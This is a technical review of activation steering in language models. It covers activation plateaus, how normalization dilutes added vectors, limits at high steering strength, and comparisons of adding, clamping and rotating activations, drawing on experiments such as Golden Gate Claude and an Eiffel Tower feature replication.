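Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested how a disturbance's direction changes its effect when its length is held fixed. They start from superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. The feature directions then can't all be perpendicular, so each active feature also produces small false signals along others. If two feature directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1, a value of 10 on one feature adds a false signal of 1 to the other. The network needs to suppress these small signals while still responding to real ones, so it should be more sensitive to a disturbance along one feature than to an equally large one spread over several.

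The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B, although Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as an exception to their findings. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used the last-token activations of 30 prompts, each five tokens long, as anchors. They rotated these activations at layer 2 and measured how far the activations moved at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over the anchors for each angle.

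They obtained 33 contrastive directions by the difference-of-means method, for concepts such as gender, wealth, French and Python. They then paired directions that overlapped little and rotated the anchors toward mixtures of each pair:

d(φ) = cos(φ) d₁ + sin(φ) d₂

Here d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular unit vectors, and φ sets the mixture, from all d₁ at 0° to all d₂ at 90°. Each pair's threshold was half the maximum response along its less responsive direction. A single threshold for all pairs had failed because sensitivities differed too much, by a factor of up to about 70 when measured by KL divergence.

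If α₁ and α₂ are the plateau-breaking angles for the two pure directions and α is the angle for a mixture, the researchers fit the exponent p in

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

This equation describes a superellipse when the two quotients are the coordinates. It is a circle at p = 2 and approaches a square as p increases.

An exponent above 2 means that a push mixing two directions has to be larger than a push along one of them to have the same effect. Suppose a push along either direction alone breaks the plateau at 30°. At p = 2, an equal mixture also breaks it at 30°. At p = 2.3, the mixture has to reach about 31.5°. If p were infinite, only the larger of the two components would matter, and the equal mixture would have to reach 45°.

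| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Mean exponent | 95% confidence interval | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 |
| SAE features | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO (optimized for a large downstream effect) | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 |
| Differences between unrelated activations | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 |
| PCA (directions of greatest variance) | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 |
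| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 |

The most demanding control uses differences between unrelated activations. These directions come from the same averaging procedure as the contrastive ones but share no concept, and their exponent is close to 2. As the researchers rotated contrastive directions toward random ones, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.

The contrastive result also held in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families. It still held with a different edited layer, threshold, source of anchor texts or measure of response, and with addition instead of rotation. Across all these variations, the mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63.

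The effect is consistent but small, a difference of about 1.5° in the example above. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that imperfect directions weaken it. In a toy network whose true features they knew, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4 for those features, and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. A language model's true features might therefore also have a higher exponent than approximate directions do, though the toy network has only two layers and an unusual nonlinearity.

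Error correction is also only one possible explanation for the plateaus, which might instead reflect a general robustness that the model learns in training, or a mechanism that returns activations to the natural manifold without regard to individual features. In either case, the exponents would still indicate that the model is more sensitive to the candidate features than to their mixtures. But a high exponent isn't enough to identify a feature. In preliminary experiments, searching for directions with high exponents also turned up some that didn't behave like features.

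### From one prediction to a long answer

If plateaus govern steering, increasing its strength should have little effect at first and then a large effect over a narrow range. Simple comprehension tests fit this pattern. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) disturbed the activations of one sentence in a prompt and then asked an easy question, such as which sentence was about animals. Every model answered perfectly until the disturbance passed some threshold. Mistral Small could still answer at dropout rates up to 0.52, which set about half of the affected values to zero.

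A model can still make sensible predictions after its activations leave a plateau. In Janiak and colleagues' interpolations, crossing the boundary led to another stable region with its own sensible prediction. Plateaus can explain why a weak edit has no effect, but they aren't enough to explain why a strong edit produces gibberish.

Most plateau experiments make one edit in an early layer and examine one forward pass over a short text. Steering often acts on middle layers, which leaves fewer layers to absorb the edit. Shinkle and Heimersheim found less pronounced plateaus when they interpolated later in the network. Steering during generation also repeats the edit over many tokens, so small effects can accumulate.

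*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that halving an activation's components in thousands of dimensions at one early layer produced a KL divergence of only 0.047, but notes that its single-pass tests don't measure long-term behavior. Divergences add up across tokens. If an edit had that average effect at every token, the total over a 200-token answer would be 9.4, enough to make the edited model's answers easy to tell from the original's.

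Louapre's model produced gibberish at a steering strength of 11, which would rotate an activation of norm 15 by about 36° if the added vector was perpendicular to it. In GPT-2 small, a single random rotation of that size had almost no effect. The two experiments used different models, layers and directions, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of repeating the disturbance. But the comparison does show why a plateau measured in one pass can't be used to set a safe strength for a whole answer.

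## What a large added vector does to normalization and output

Activation plateaus absorb only small disturbances. A large added vector also weakens the rest of the activation through normalization, whatever concept the vector represents.

Suppose an activation h has length 10, and v is a unit vector perpendicular to it. Adding αv to h gives a vector of length √(100 + α²), which RMSNorm rescales to the same length it would give h alone. The component along h is then 10/√(100 + α²) of that length, and the component along v is α/√(100 + α²) of it.

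| Strength α | Length before normalization | Share along h | Share along v |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 11.2 | 89% | 45% |
| 10 | 14.1 | 71% | 71% |
| 50 | 51.0 | 20% | 98% |

(The shares are the sides of a right triangle, so it is their squares that add up to 100%.)

The next block therefore receives a weaker version of the original signal. At a strength of 50, a feed-forward unit's input from h falls from 2 to 0.4, plus whatever v contributes. The final normalization can shrink the logit gaps between tokens in the same way. Suppose the unedited model gives one token a logit 5 higher than another's, which means odds of 148 to 1, and v contributes equally to both logits. If the shares in the table applied at the last layer, the odds would fall to 88 to 1 at a strength of 5, 34 to 1 at 10, and 2.7 to 1 at 50. This has the same effect as sampling at a higher temperature.

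Generated text can become gibberish long before the added vector outweighs the original activation. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, where activation norms were about 15, the original direction kept 88% of the normalized length at a strength of 8, which worked, and 81% at a strength of 11, which produced gibberish. A preference of 5 logits would still be about 4 logits at the higher strength. This weakening is too small to explain the collapse alone, so much of the damage probably comes from how later layers respond to the added direction and from errors that build up over many tokens.

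### The limit at very high strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved what happens to the output as α grows without bound. If h is the activation at the steered layer, the activation after the last layer is

h + αv + R(α)

where R(α) is the sum of everything the later attention and feed-forward blocks add. The proof depends on R(α) staying below some fixed size however large α becomes.

As α grows, the added vector αv comes to dominate the residual stream because each block receives a normalized input. Before the learned scale, RMSNorm outputs a vector of length √d, where d is the number of coordinates. A feed-forward block is a continuous function, so its output has a maximum size over all inputs of that length. An attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, so its output can't be longer than the longest of them. Each value vector is a normalized vector multiplied by a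 fixed matrix, so its length is also bounded. A finite number of blocks can therefore add only a bounded amount, while αv keeps growing.

Since normalization ignores length, dividing its input by α doesn't change the result. The input then becomes v + (h + R(α))/α, and the second term shrinks to zero. The logits y(α) therefore approach

y(α) → LN(v)Wᵀ

where LN is the final normalization and W is the unembedding matrix. For large negative strengths, the limit is LN(−v)Wᵀ. Neither formula contains h or the prompt, so the model predicts the next token with the same probabilities whatever the user asked.

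The result holds for models that normalize the input of each block and add the block's output to an unnormalized residual stream, as most current language models do. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume that the researcher adds a nonzero vector v at every token position of the prompt. If the model uses LayerNorm, the coordinates of v also can't all be equal, because LayerNorm would subtract their average and leave nothing of v. The proof doesn't depend on how the model was trained or where v came from, so it covers random vectors too. It also holds if later layers partly cancel the added vector, as Patrawala and colleagues observed, because the corrections those layers add are bounded.

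The prompt stops mattering only when αv is much longer than h + R(α), and the theorem doesn't give the strength at which this happens. Suppose v is a unit vector and h + R(α) is never longer than 100. At α = 1,000, the final activation is within 6° of v, but at α = 100 it could still point in a very different direction.

### Between zero and the limit

For ordinary strengths, Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyze a much simpler model. It has one activation per context and a matrix that turns activations into logits, with no layers or normalization. They assume that the vocabulary divides into separate concepts, that every context contains tokens from a single concept, and that a token is more likely after a context from its own concept. They also assume that the trained model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly.

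In this model, steering with a difference-of-means vector multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one:

p_α(z) = p(z) exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) exp(αM(z′))

M(z) is the average log-probability of token z over contexts that show the concept, minus its average over contexts that don't. It is positive for tokens that belong to the target concept and zero or negative for the rest. The formula follows because the logits are a linear function of the activation, so a difference between average activations becomes a difference between average logits.

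For example, in a three-token vocabulary with joy as the target concept, "joyful" has M = 2, "pleasant" has M = 1 and "the" has M = 0. Their probabilities in some unrelated context are 1%, 9% and 90%.

| Strength α | "joyful" | "pleasant" | "the" | Both joy tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 26% | 32% | 43% | 57% |
| 4 | 84% | 14% | 3% | 97% |
| 6 | 98% | 2% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

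The probability of "pleasant" rises and then falls. As steering strength increases, a token gains probability as long as its M is above the average M, weighted by the current probabilities. Steering moves probability toward tokens with high M, which raises this average until it exceeds the M of all tokens except those with the highest M. Most tokens therefore rise and then fall, while those with the highest M rise throughout and those with the lowest M fall throughout. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens inside it. Over some range of strengths, the concept can therefore be prominent while several words are still likely.

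The combined probability of the joy tokens, F, follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. F increases at a rate proportional to F(1 − F) times the gap between the average M inside the concept and outside it. Growth is slow at first because the joy tokens have little probability, and at the end because little probability remains to be moved.

Cross-entropy rises with the square of α near zero:

ΔCE ≈ ½ Var(M) α²

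Var(M) is the variance of M under the unsteered probabilities, averaged over contexts. The increase has no term proportional to α because the unsteered model already predicts its training data as well as possible, so the curve starts at its lowest point. In the three-token example, the variance is 0.118, so the increase is about 0.0006 at a strength of 0.1 and four times as much at 0.2.

A degradation curve that starts out nearly flat, as in an activation plateau, does not by itself show that a network is correcting an error. The simplified model's cross-entropy also starts out nearly flat, even though the model has no later layers that could compensate for an edit.

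Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily harms overall performance, but their theory assumes perfect training. A real model isn't at the exact optimum for every collection of text, so a small edit could improve its predictions on some collections.

At high strengths, the simplified model's cross-entropy would keep rising roughly in proportion to α without normalization, as probability concentrated further on the same few tokens. In a transformer, the logits approach fixed values, so the cross-entropy levels off.

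### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on a one-layer GPT they trained, three sizes of GPT-2, two Gemma 3 models, three Qwen 3 models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They steered the models toward 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying, mathematics and medicine.

To study individual tokens, the researchers raised the vector's strength, α, to 200, picked the eight most likely next tokens at that strength, and traced how the probability of each had changed as α increased. Most of the probabilities rose and then fell, and a few rose throughout, as predicted. This method selects tokens that remain likely at very high strength, so it shows little about the rest of the vocabulary. With vectors scaled to length 1, the researchers needed a strength of 2,000 for the same test.

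The surviving tokens mostly fit the concept. At a strength of 200, the ten most likely tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy, and "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for mathematics. This is consistent with the limit, in which the unembedding matrix translates v directly into words. Edits in early layers produced related tokens less often, probably because directions in those layers correspond less closely to how the final layer represents output words.

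As predicted, cross-entropy on web text was lowest near zero steering strength in every model, rose in both directions, and leveled off at high strength. MMLU accuracy fell as the researchers steered models toward evil.

The sigmoid was less reliable when the researchers sampled 32 completions of each of 12 prompts at each strength and had Gemma 3 12B judge whether the concept was present. The curves followed a sigmoid more often than not, but were less regular for edits in early layers, for Llama 2 and for harder concepts such as lying. In some cases, the most likely token over a range of strengths was a hyphen or a period rather than a word related to the concept, and the output degenerated into punctuation.

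Some of the irregularity came from the judge. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B toward evil, the measured presence of evil rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise was largely spurious because the judge counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter judging prompt, with examples of similar words that should not count, removed much of that early rise.

The original judging prompt also accepted any word linked to the concept, even in text that made no sense, so a high score at high strength doesn't mean the model gives useful answers. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) used automated graders to score persona expression, coherence and relevance separately, at coefficients from 1 to 20. Persona expression peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then fell, while coherence and relevance dropped steadily toward zero. The difference between the two results may come largely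 from how the graders treat incoherent text.

Yes-or-no questions can measure the effect of steering without a judge. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say various statements while steering it toward personas such as psychopathy. They also put up to 128 examples of the persona's answers in the prompt. Within a limited range of steering strengths (−3 to 3 for three personas, −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two), each unit of strength added a constant amount to the log-odds of the persona's answer, so its probability followed a sigmoid. The examples also added to the log-odds, separately from steering. A formula with four fitted parameters predicted held-out results with an average correlation of 0.98.

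Beyond some strength, the model's agreement with the persona fell back to 50%, even when the prompt contained many examples. The limit theorem could explain this. The persona answered "yes" to half of the questions and "no" to the rest, so a model that answers "yes" with the same probability to every question will match the persona half the time, whatever that probability is. Bigelow and colleagues instead suggest that the model represents the concept linearly only within part of its activation space. Both explanations can be true, since the linear relationship must break down before the output stops depending on the prompt.

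### Natural norm growth across layers

Activation norms tend to grow with depth, so the same vector can be a large edit at an early layer and a small one at a late layer. In 2023 measurements of GPT-2 XL, norms grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41. At that rate, each layer would add a vector about 30% as long as the existing residual stream if its contribution were perpendicular to the stream.

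Norm growth varies widely between models. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, found that norms grew by a factor of 4.3 over the layers they analyzed in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. They also report per-layer growth of 11.1%, 7.7% and 32.6%, but Qwen's norm can't grow by 32.6% at each of its 36 layers, since five layers at that rate would multiply it by 4.1. Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, note that norms often grow by several orders of magnitude between the input embeddings and the final layers.

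*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple argument for why growth in the stream's length is useful. Suppose 25 layers each add an independent vector of length 1. Their sum has a length of about √25 = 5, so the next layer's output must also have a length of about 5 to overwrite it. Later layers therefore need larger outputs to have the same influence, and those outputs lengthen the stream further.

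The learned scale in the normalization step probably helps produce these larger outputs. Srivastava and Kanan examined 16 models from nine families and found that this scale tends to grow with depth, so later blocks receive larger inputs. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out that the growth also does little harm in the forward pass, since each block normalizes its input.

However, later layers' contributions don't always grow in proportion to the residual stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the size of each layer's contribution relative to the stream drops sharply near the middle of the network and stays low until the last few layers. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues that a large residual norm makes it hard for later layers to change the stream much. In its experiments,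 standard models reached norms up to 120 times those of a design meant to avoid this problem.

Like any other early contribution, a steering vector added at an early layer is at a disadvantage because the residual stream grows in later layers. At 4.5% growth per layer, the stream becomes 1.045²⁰ = 2.41 times as long over 20 layers. If no layer amplifies or cancels the added vector, its length relative to the stream falls to 1/2.41, or about 41%, of its initial value. Over the layer ranges that Dhor and Chen analyzed, the corresponding figure would be 67% in Gemma-2-2B and 23% in Qwen3-8B-Base.

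*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) gives a bound that shows how LayerNorm protects later blocks. If two activations are a distance ε apart, LayerNorm's outputs for them (before the learned scale) differ by at most ε/s, where s is the smaller of the two standard deviations of their coordinates. An edit of length 8 changes the normalized activation by at most 16 if s is 0.5, and by at most 4 if s is 2.

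The 41% figure describes only the added vector. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) notes that, in general, normalization weakens a disturbance more when the stream vector is longer, but the weight matrices in between can amplify it. Which effect is larger has to be measured. The disturbance can also change direction. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) compared the shift that an early steering vector causes in later layers with the steering vectors trained for those layers, and the two quickly became almost perpendicular. An early edit may therefore have a large effect at the output even when little of the original vector remains there.

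### Strength relative to the local norm

Scaling the strength to the activation's norm, as Vitenko did, corrects for this growth. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) does the same and tests fractions of the norm from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

Useful steering strengths, measured relative to activation size, are similar in at least two cases. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) measures strength in units of the typical activation size at the steered layer. It reports that 0.4 was a good compromise between a visible effect and coherent text for most of the SAE features used. Each promising feature was then tested at strengths from 0.05 to 0.75, and the highest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent was kept. The Eiffel Tower vector worked at about 0.5. If the added vector is perpendicular to the activation, the component along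 the activation's original direction is 93% of the normalized length at 0.4, 89% at 0.5 and 80% at 0.75.

A relative scale still doesn't make all strengths comparable, because many experiments edit several layers at once. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) added difference-of-means vectors at layers 0 to 15 of Qwen3.5-27B. All 313 answers passed a coherence test at strength 1, but only 63 passed at strength 3 and 4 at strength 5. Each layer's vector adds to what remains of the earlier ones, so the total disturbance can be far larger than one would expect from the strength at any one layer.

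### Anthropic's sweep of 29 features

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested how far researchers can steer Claude 3 Sonnet before it loses general ability. The researchers added the directions of 29 SAE features related to social bias and political ideology, each at nine strengths ("steering factors") between −20 and 20. They measured accuracy on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research.

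Accuracy was highest between factors of −5 and 5 and fell steeply outside that range. The curves were noisy because the researchers sampled only ten answers per question to estimate each probability. Even so, the useful range was about the same for all 29 features, which surprised them.

Normalization could help explain the shared range. How much it shrinks the original signal depends on the added vector's length and its angle to the activation, not on the concept the vector represents. If the vectors added for different features at the same layer have similar lengths at a given factor, they should weaken the rest of the activation by similar amounts. That would explain why the features have similar limits, but not why the limit is at 5.

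A feature could change more than its label suggested even when benchmark scores stayed stable. Within the range of −5 to 5, a feature labeled as awareness of gender bias raised measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. An anti-abortion feature changed the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature specifically about immigration. The edits covered the user's question as well as the model's answer, so some of these effects may come from a change in how the model processed the question. The researchers note that adding a constant may produce internal states that are extreme or "ungrammatical" for the model.

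Multiple-choice accuracy may also overstate the safe range of steering strengths for longer writing, because multiple-choice questions need only short answers. *Steering at the Source* (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B and found that declines on knowledge and fluency benchmarks didn't predict the loss of coherence in generated text. Coherence collapsed at lower strengths when the researchers amplified an extreme persona than when they steered toward neutral behavior. If v is perpendicular to the activation, adding v and subtracting it shrink the original signal equally, so this asymmetry suggests that the direction of the edit matters as well as its length.

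Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose first finding the highest strength before the model clearly degenerates, for example by giving nearly all the probability to a few tokens or producing output that no longer depends on the prompt. They suggest then searching below that point for the strength that best expresses the concept while keeping the rise in cross-entropy within a set limit. Their theory also implies that the best strength varies by prompt, because the point at which a token's probability peaks depends on how likely the token was before the edit.

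## Adding, clamping and rotating activations compared

A limit on steering strength caps how far additive steering moves an activation, but doesn't determine where it ends up. If the activation already has a large component along the steering vector, adding the same vector moves it to a more extreme position. Clamping fixes the end position instead of the distance moved, and rotation changes the activation's direction without changing its length.

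### The operations as formulas

Let v be a steering vector of length 1. Any activation h is the sum of a part along v and a remainder perpendicular to v:

h = pv + qu

The projection p = h·v measures how far the activation h extends along the unit vector v. The remainder of h is perpendicular to v, with length q and direction given by the unit vector u, so the activation's norm is √(p² + q²). Additive steering, h′ = h + αv, changes the projection from p to p + α and leaves the remainder unchanged.

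Clamping the projection to a level c moves each activation by whatever distance is needed:

h′ = h + (c − p)v

With c = 0 this removes the direction from the activation entirely, which researchers call directional ablation. A cap is milder. It changes the projection only if it lies outside a range from c₁ to c₂:

h′ = h + (min(max(p, c₁), c₂) − p)v

The formula for SAE features starts from the fact that an activation equals the SAE's reconstruction plus an error e, so h = b + Σᵢ fᵢwᵢ + e. Setting one feature's value fₖ to c and keeping every other term, including the error, gives

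h′ = h + (c − fₖ)wₖ

The constant, the other features and the error cancel, so the edit moves the activation only along wₖ. An edit that dropped the error would also remove everything the SAE doesn't reconstruct.

Clamping a projection and clamping a feature can have different effects. The encoder computes fₖ with its own weights and sets it to zero on most tokens, while the projection is the component of h along the direction. Suppose wₖ has length 1 and a token has a projection of 6 but a feature value of 4. Clamping the projection to 8 adds 2 along the direction, while clamping the feature to 8 adds 4 and raises the projection to 10.

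Rotation at constant length turns the activation until the cosine of its angle to v is γ:

h′ = √(p² + q²) × (γv + √(1 − γ²) u)

The table shows how these operations change the activations of two tokens, which have projections of 0 and 6. Both activations have a norm of 15, which is typical of layer 15 in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Operation | Projection 0 becomes | Projection 6 becomes | Norms afterward |
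| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add 8 | 8 | 14 | 17.0 and 19.6 |
| Clamp to 8 | 8 | 8 | 17.0 and 15.9 |
| Cap to the range 4 to 8 | 4 | 6 | 15.5 and 15.0 |
| Rotate to a cosine of 0.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15.0 and 15.0 |

### Overshoot and forced jumps

The second token might have a projection of 6 because the model has already started writing about the concept. Adding 8 then overshoots to 14, although 8 was enough for the first token.

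This overshoot comes from the text the model has already written. An edit applied after layer 15 doesn't directly affect computations in that layer or earlier ones, even for later tokens. It can change a later token's unedited activation at layer 15 only by changing which words the model writes. Once those words are about the Eiffel Tower, the projection is higher even before the next edit, but additive steering still adds the same amount. Clamping prevents the overshoot because it adds less when the projection is already high.

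Clamping can also cause a large change in the activation of a token that has nothing to do with the concept. A comma's projection of −4 changes by 12 when clamped to 8, but by only 8 when 8 is added. Clamping also gives every token the same projection, so later layers can no longer use that direction to distinguish words about the concept from other words. Adding preserves the gap of 6 between the two tokens in the table.

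Adding and clamping are more alike with SAE features. Feature values are never negative, so clamping a feature to a positive level c never moves an activation further toward the concept than adding c would. When the feature is inactive, the two edits are identical. Any one feature is inactive on most tokens, so the two methods should differ little until the text involves the concept.

### Golden Gate Claude

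In May 2024, Anthropic made a demonstration called Golden Gate Claude public for 24 hours. Anthropic had clamped an SAE feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, so the model kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge or answered as if it were the bridge.

Templeton and colleagues clamp a feature by replacing its value at every token position, including those in the prompt, while keeping the SAE's reconstruction error. Their SAEs read the residual stream halfway through the model. They set the clamped value as a multiple of the highest value the feature reached on the SAE's training data. Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its maximum made the model identify itself as the bridge. Clamping a transit infrastructure feature to 5 times its maximum made the model mention a bridge. They usually tried multiples between −10 and 10. At around 100 times the maximum, in either direction, the model typically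 produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

The researchers usually had to activate a feature beyond any level seen in the training data to get interesting effects. They suggest this is because a concept normally activates several related features at once, so a single feature has to be unusually strong to make up for the missing ones.

They also compared clamping with adding a difference-of-means vector built from a few examples. The added vector worked about as well as the clamped feature in two of seven cases, but only the feature steered the model usefully in the other five. The added vectors pointed in different directions from the features, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clamping.

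### The Eiffel Tower experiment

The Eiffel Tower experiment of November 2025 was an attempt to reproduce Golden Gate Claude with an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It used an SAE feature at layer 15 of 32, the only clear Eiffel Tower feature found in that layer. The feature's highest recorded value was 4.77.

The first tests used addition and showed that the right strength depends on the prompt. When the prompt asked for business ideas, a strength of 8 had no obvious effect on the answer, while a strength of 11 made the model clearly mention the tower. For the prompt "Who are you?", 11 was too high.

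A sweep then covered a range of strengths with 50 prompts, a temperature of 1.0 and answers of up to 256 tokens. At low strengths the model behaved normally and never mentioned the tower. It began to mention the tower at about half the typical activation norm, and its fluency and instruction following fell abruptly around the same point. At higher strengths it stopped mentioning the tower and wrote strings such as "E E E E E". This resembles the large-strength limit, in which the output depends on the steering vector and not on the prompt.

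The best strength was close to the threshold, about twice the feature's recorded maximum. A larger test at that strength used 400 prompts and answers of up to 512 tokens. The table gives the average grades, out of 2.

| Measure | Additive steering | Instruction in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Presence of the concept | 1.03 | not stated |
| Following the instruction | 1.35 | not stated |
| Fluency | 0.78 | 1.55 |
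| Harmonic mean | 0.44 | 1.67 |

The harmonic mean of the three average grades for steering is 1.0, but the harmonic means of the individual answers average 0.44. An answer with a zero on any grade has a harmonic mean of zero, so the lower figure implies that many answers scored zero on at least one grade.

Clamping at the same strength made the concept appear more, both in the judge's grades and in a count of answers containing "Eiffel". Fluency and instruction following didn't get worse. The gain is modest but useful, since stronger additive steering had always reduced fluency.

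However, this isn't the gain we would expect from preventing overshoot, which should mainly reduce gibberish and improve fluency. The model may instead have features that suppress the concept when it becomes too strong, and clamping may override them. The steered model sometimes claimed to be the tower and then took it back, which fits this idea. But a clamp at layer 15 can override only suppression that has already lowered the feature by that layer. Since edits affect the first 15 layers only through the text, any such suppression would have to be a response to what the model had written.

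Fluency improved with a lower sampling temperature of 0.5 and a repetition penalty of 1.1, which lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared. Neither setting changes the steered activation, so they only reduce a symptom of the edit.

The experiment also tested whether steering several features at once would work better, as Templeton and colleagues' explanation might suggest. Steering two features in different layers, or eight features across four layers, improved the overall score only marginally. This is only weak evidence against their explanation, which concerns features that are active together, because the eight features came from different layers and may have been mostly copies of the same information.

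### Why 10 times the maximum worked for Claude

For the Llama feature, Anthropic's range of 5 to 10 times the maximum activation would correspond to strengths between 24 and 48. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, strengths above 20 almost always produced gibberish.

Much of this discrepancy could come from measuring strength in multiples of a feature's maximum. The Eiffel Tower feature's maximum was 4.77, or 32% of a typical activation norm of 15, so 10 times the maximum is more than three times the norm. If the Golden Gate feature's maximum were 5% of the norm in Claude, 10 times the maximum would be half the norm, the same relative strength that worked in Llama. Multiples of the maximum can therefore be compared between SAEs only if the ratio of maximum to norm is known for each feature.

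Templeton and colleagues also note that the penalty they used in training makes SAEs underestimate feature values. If the recorded maximum is too low, the multiple overstates the size of the edit. Claude 3 Sonnet may also tolerate stronger edits than an 8-billion-parameter model, but the multiples alone don't show this.

### The opposite result on Gemma models

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared adding and clamping on a much larger set of concepts and found that clamping was worse. The researchers used 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, the models answered ten instructions at 14 strengths, in up to 128 tokens. The researchers chose the best strength on half of the instructions and measured the score on the other half.

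Their clamping sets a feature to a chosen value and keeps the reconstruction error, as Anthropic's does. They also tested "minimum clamping", which raises lower values to the chosen one but leaves higher values unchanged. The scores below are harmonic means on the same scale from 0 to 2.

| Model and layer | Adding | Clamping | Minimum clamping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.177 | 0.063 | 0.074 |
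| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.151 | 0.061 | 0.072 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.191 | 0.126 | 0.123 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 0.140 | 0.120 | 0.090 |
| Average | 0.165 | 0.088 | 0.090 |

All of these scores are low compared with prompting, which averaged 0.894, so both methods in the table usually failed. The gap between them also depends on the model. Adding scored more than twice as high as clamping in the 2B model, but clamping did better on about half of the concepts at layer 31 of the 9B model.

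Several differences between the experiments could explain why they disagree. The Eiffel Tower feature was chosen by hand for its clear meaning. Wu and colleagues used features with automatically generated labels, which they say tend to describe individual tokens and miss broader ideas. But poor labels should hurt adding as well as clamping, so they explain the low scores better than the gap between the two methods.

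Answer length is another possible explanation. Overshoot begins only after the model has started writing about the concept, so clamping has more opportunity to help in a 512-token answer than in a 128-token one. But the Eiffel Tower experiment found no gain in fluency, which preventing overshoot should improve most.

The encoder may matter more, because adding uses only a feature's direction, while clamping also needs the encoder to measure the feature's current value. For Gemma-2-2B, Wu and colleagues used SAEs trained on the base model to steer the instruction-tuned version. If the encoder measures values inaccurately in the tuned model, clamping adds the wrong amount, but simple addition is unaffected. This would fit the larger gap in the 2B model, although the models also differ in size. The Eiffel Tower experiment clamped "the same steering vector" that it had added. That wording suggests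 it set the activation's projection onto the vector, which doesn't require an encoder, but it could also describe a feature clamp.

A related problem is that the formula Wu and colleagues print subtracts the encoder's raw output, taken before inactive features are set to zero. If their code does the same, clamping changes tokens by an unintended amount even when the feature is inactive. This might also help explain why very low clamping levels affected the models much as very high ones did, which Wu and colleagues call odd. If the raw output is usually somewhere in the middle, both extremes require a large movement. However, a low level would then push away from the concept, whereas Wu and colleagues found that it made the concept more prominent.

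Gemma's activation norms also vary more than Llama's, but this does not convincingly explain the disagreement. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured norms at the last prompt token, three quarters of the way through each model. The standard deviation was 53% of the mean in Gemma-2-9B and 8% in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Clamping to a fixed level is therefore a strong edit for some Gemma tokens and a weak one for others, but so is adding a fixed vector. The Gemma measurement also comes from layer 31, where clamping came closest to matching addition.

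Finally, Wu and colleagues tuned the strengths of adding and clamping separately for each concept, while the Eiffel Tower experiment clamped at the strength that was best for adding. The same strength can have a larger effect in one method than in the other, as the comma example showed, so Wu and colleagues' comparison is fairer. It also covers far more concepts. The Eiffel Tower result shows that clamping can help in one case, but it isn't a reason to prefer clamping in general.

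### Moving only tokens below a threshold

A clamp can avoid some unnecessary changes by leaving tokens alone when their projection is already high enough. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) presents two such methods. Both use a classifier fit to activations from, for example, honest and dishonest answers. The classifier supplies the steering direction v and a threshold m that separates the two groups.

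Steer-to-Target-Projection clamps the projection to a target s, but only if it is below the threshold:

h′ = h + (s − p)v if p < m

The target is the average projection of the desired group plus a chosen number of standard deviations. Steer-to-Mirror-Projection instead moves a token in proportion to its distance below the threshold:

h′ = h + 2α(m − p)v if p < m

At α = 1, this reflects the projection to the same distance on the other side. Both methods leave tokens at or above the threshold unchanged.

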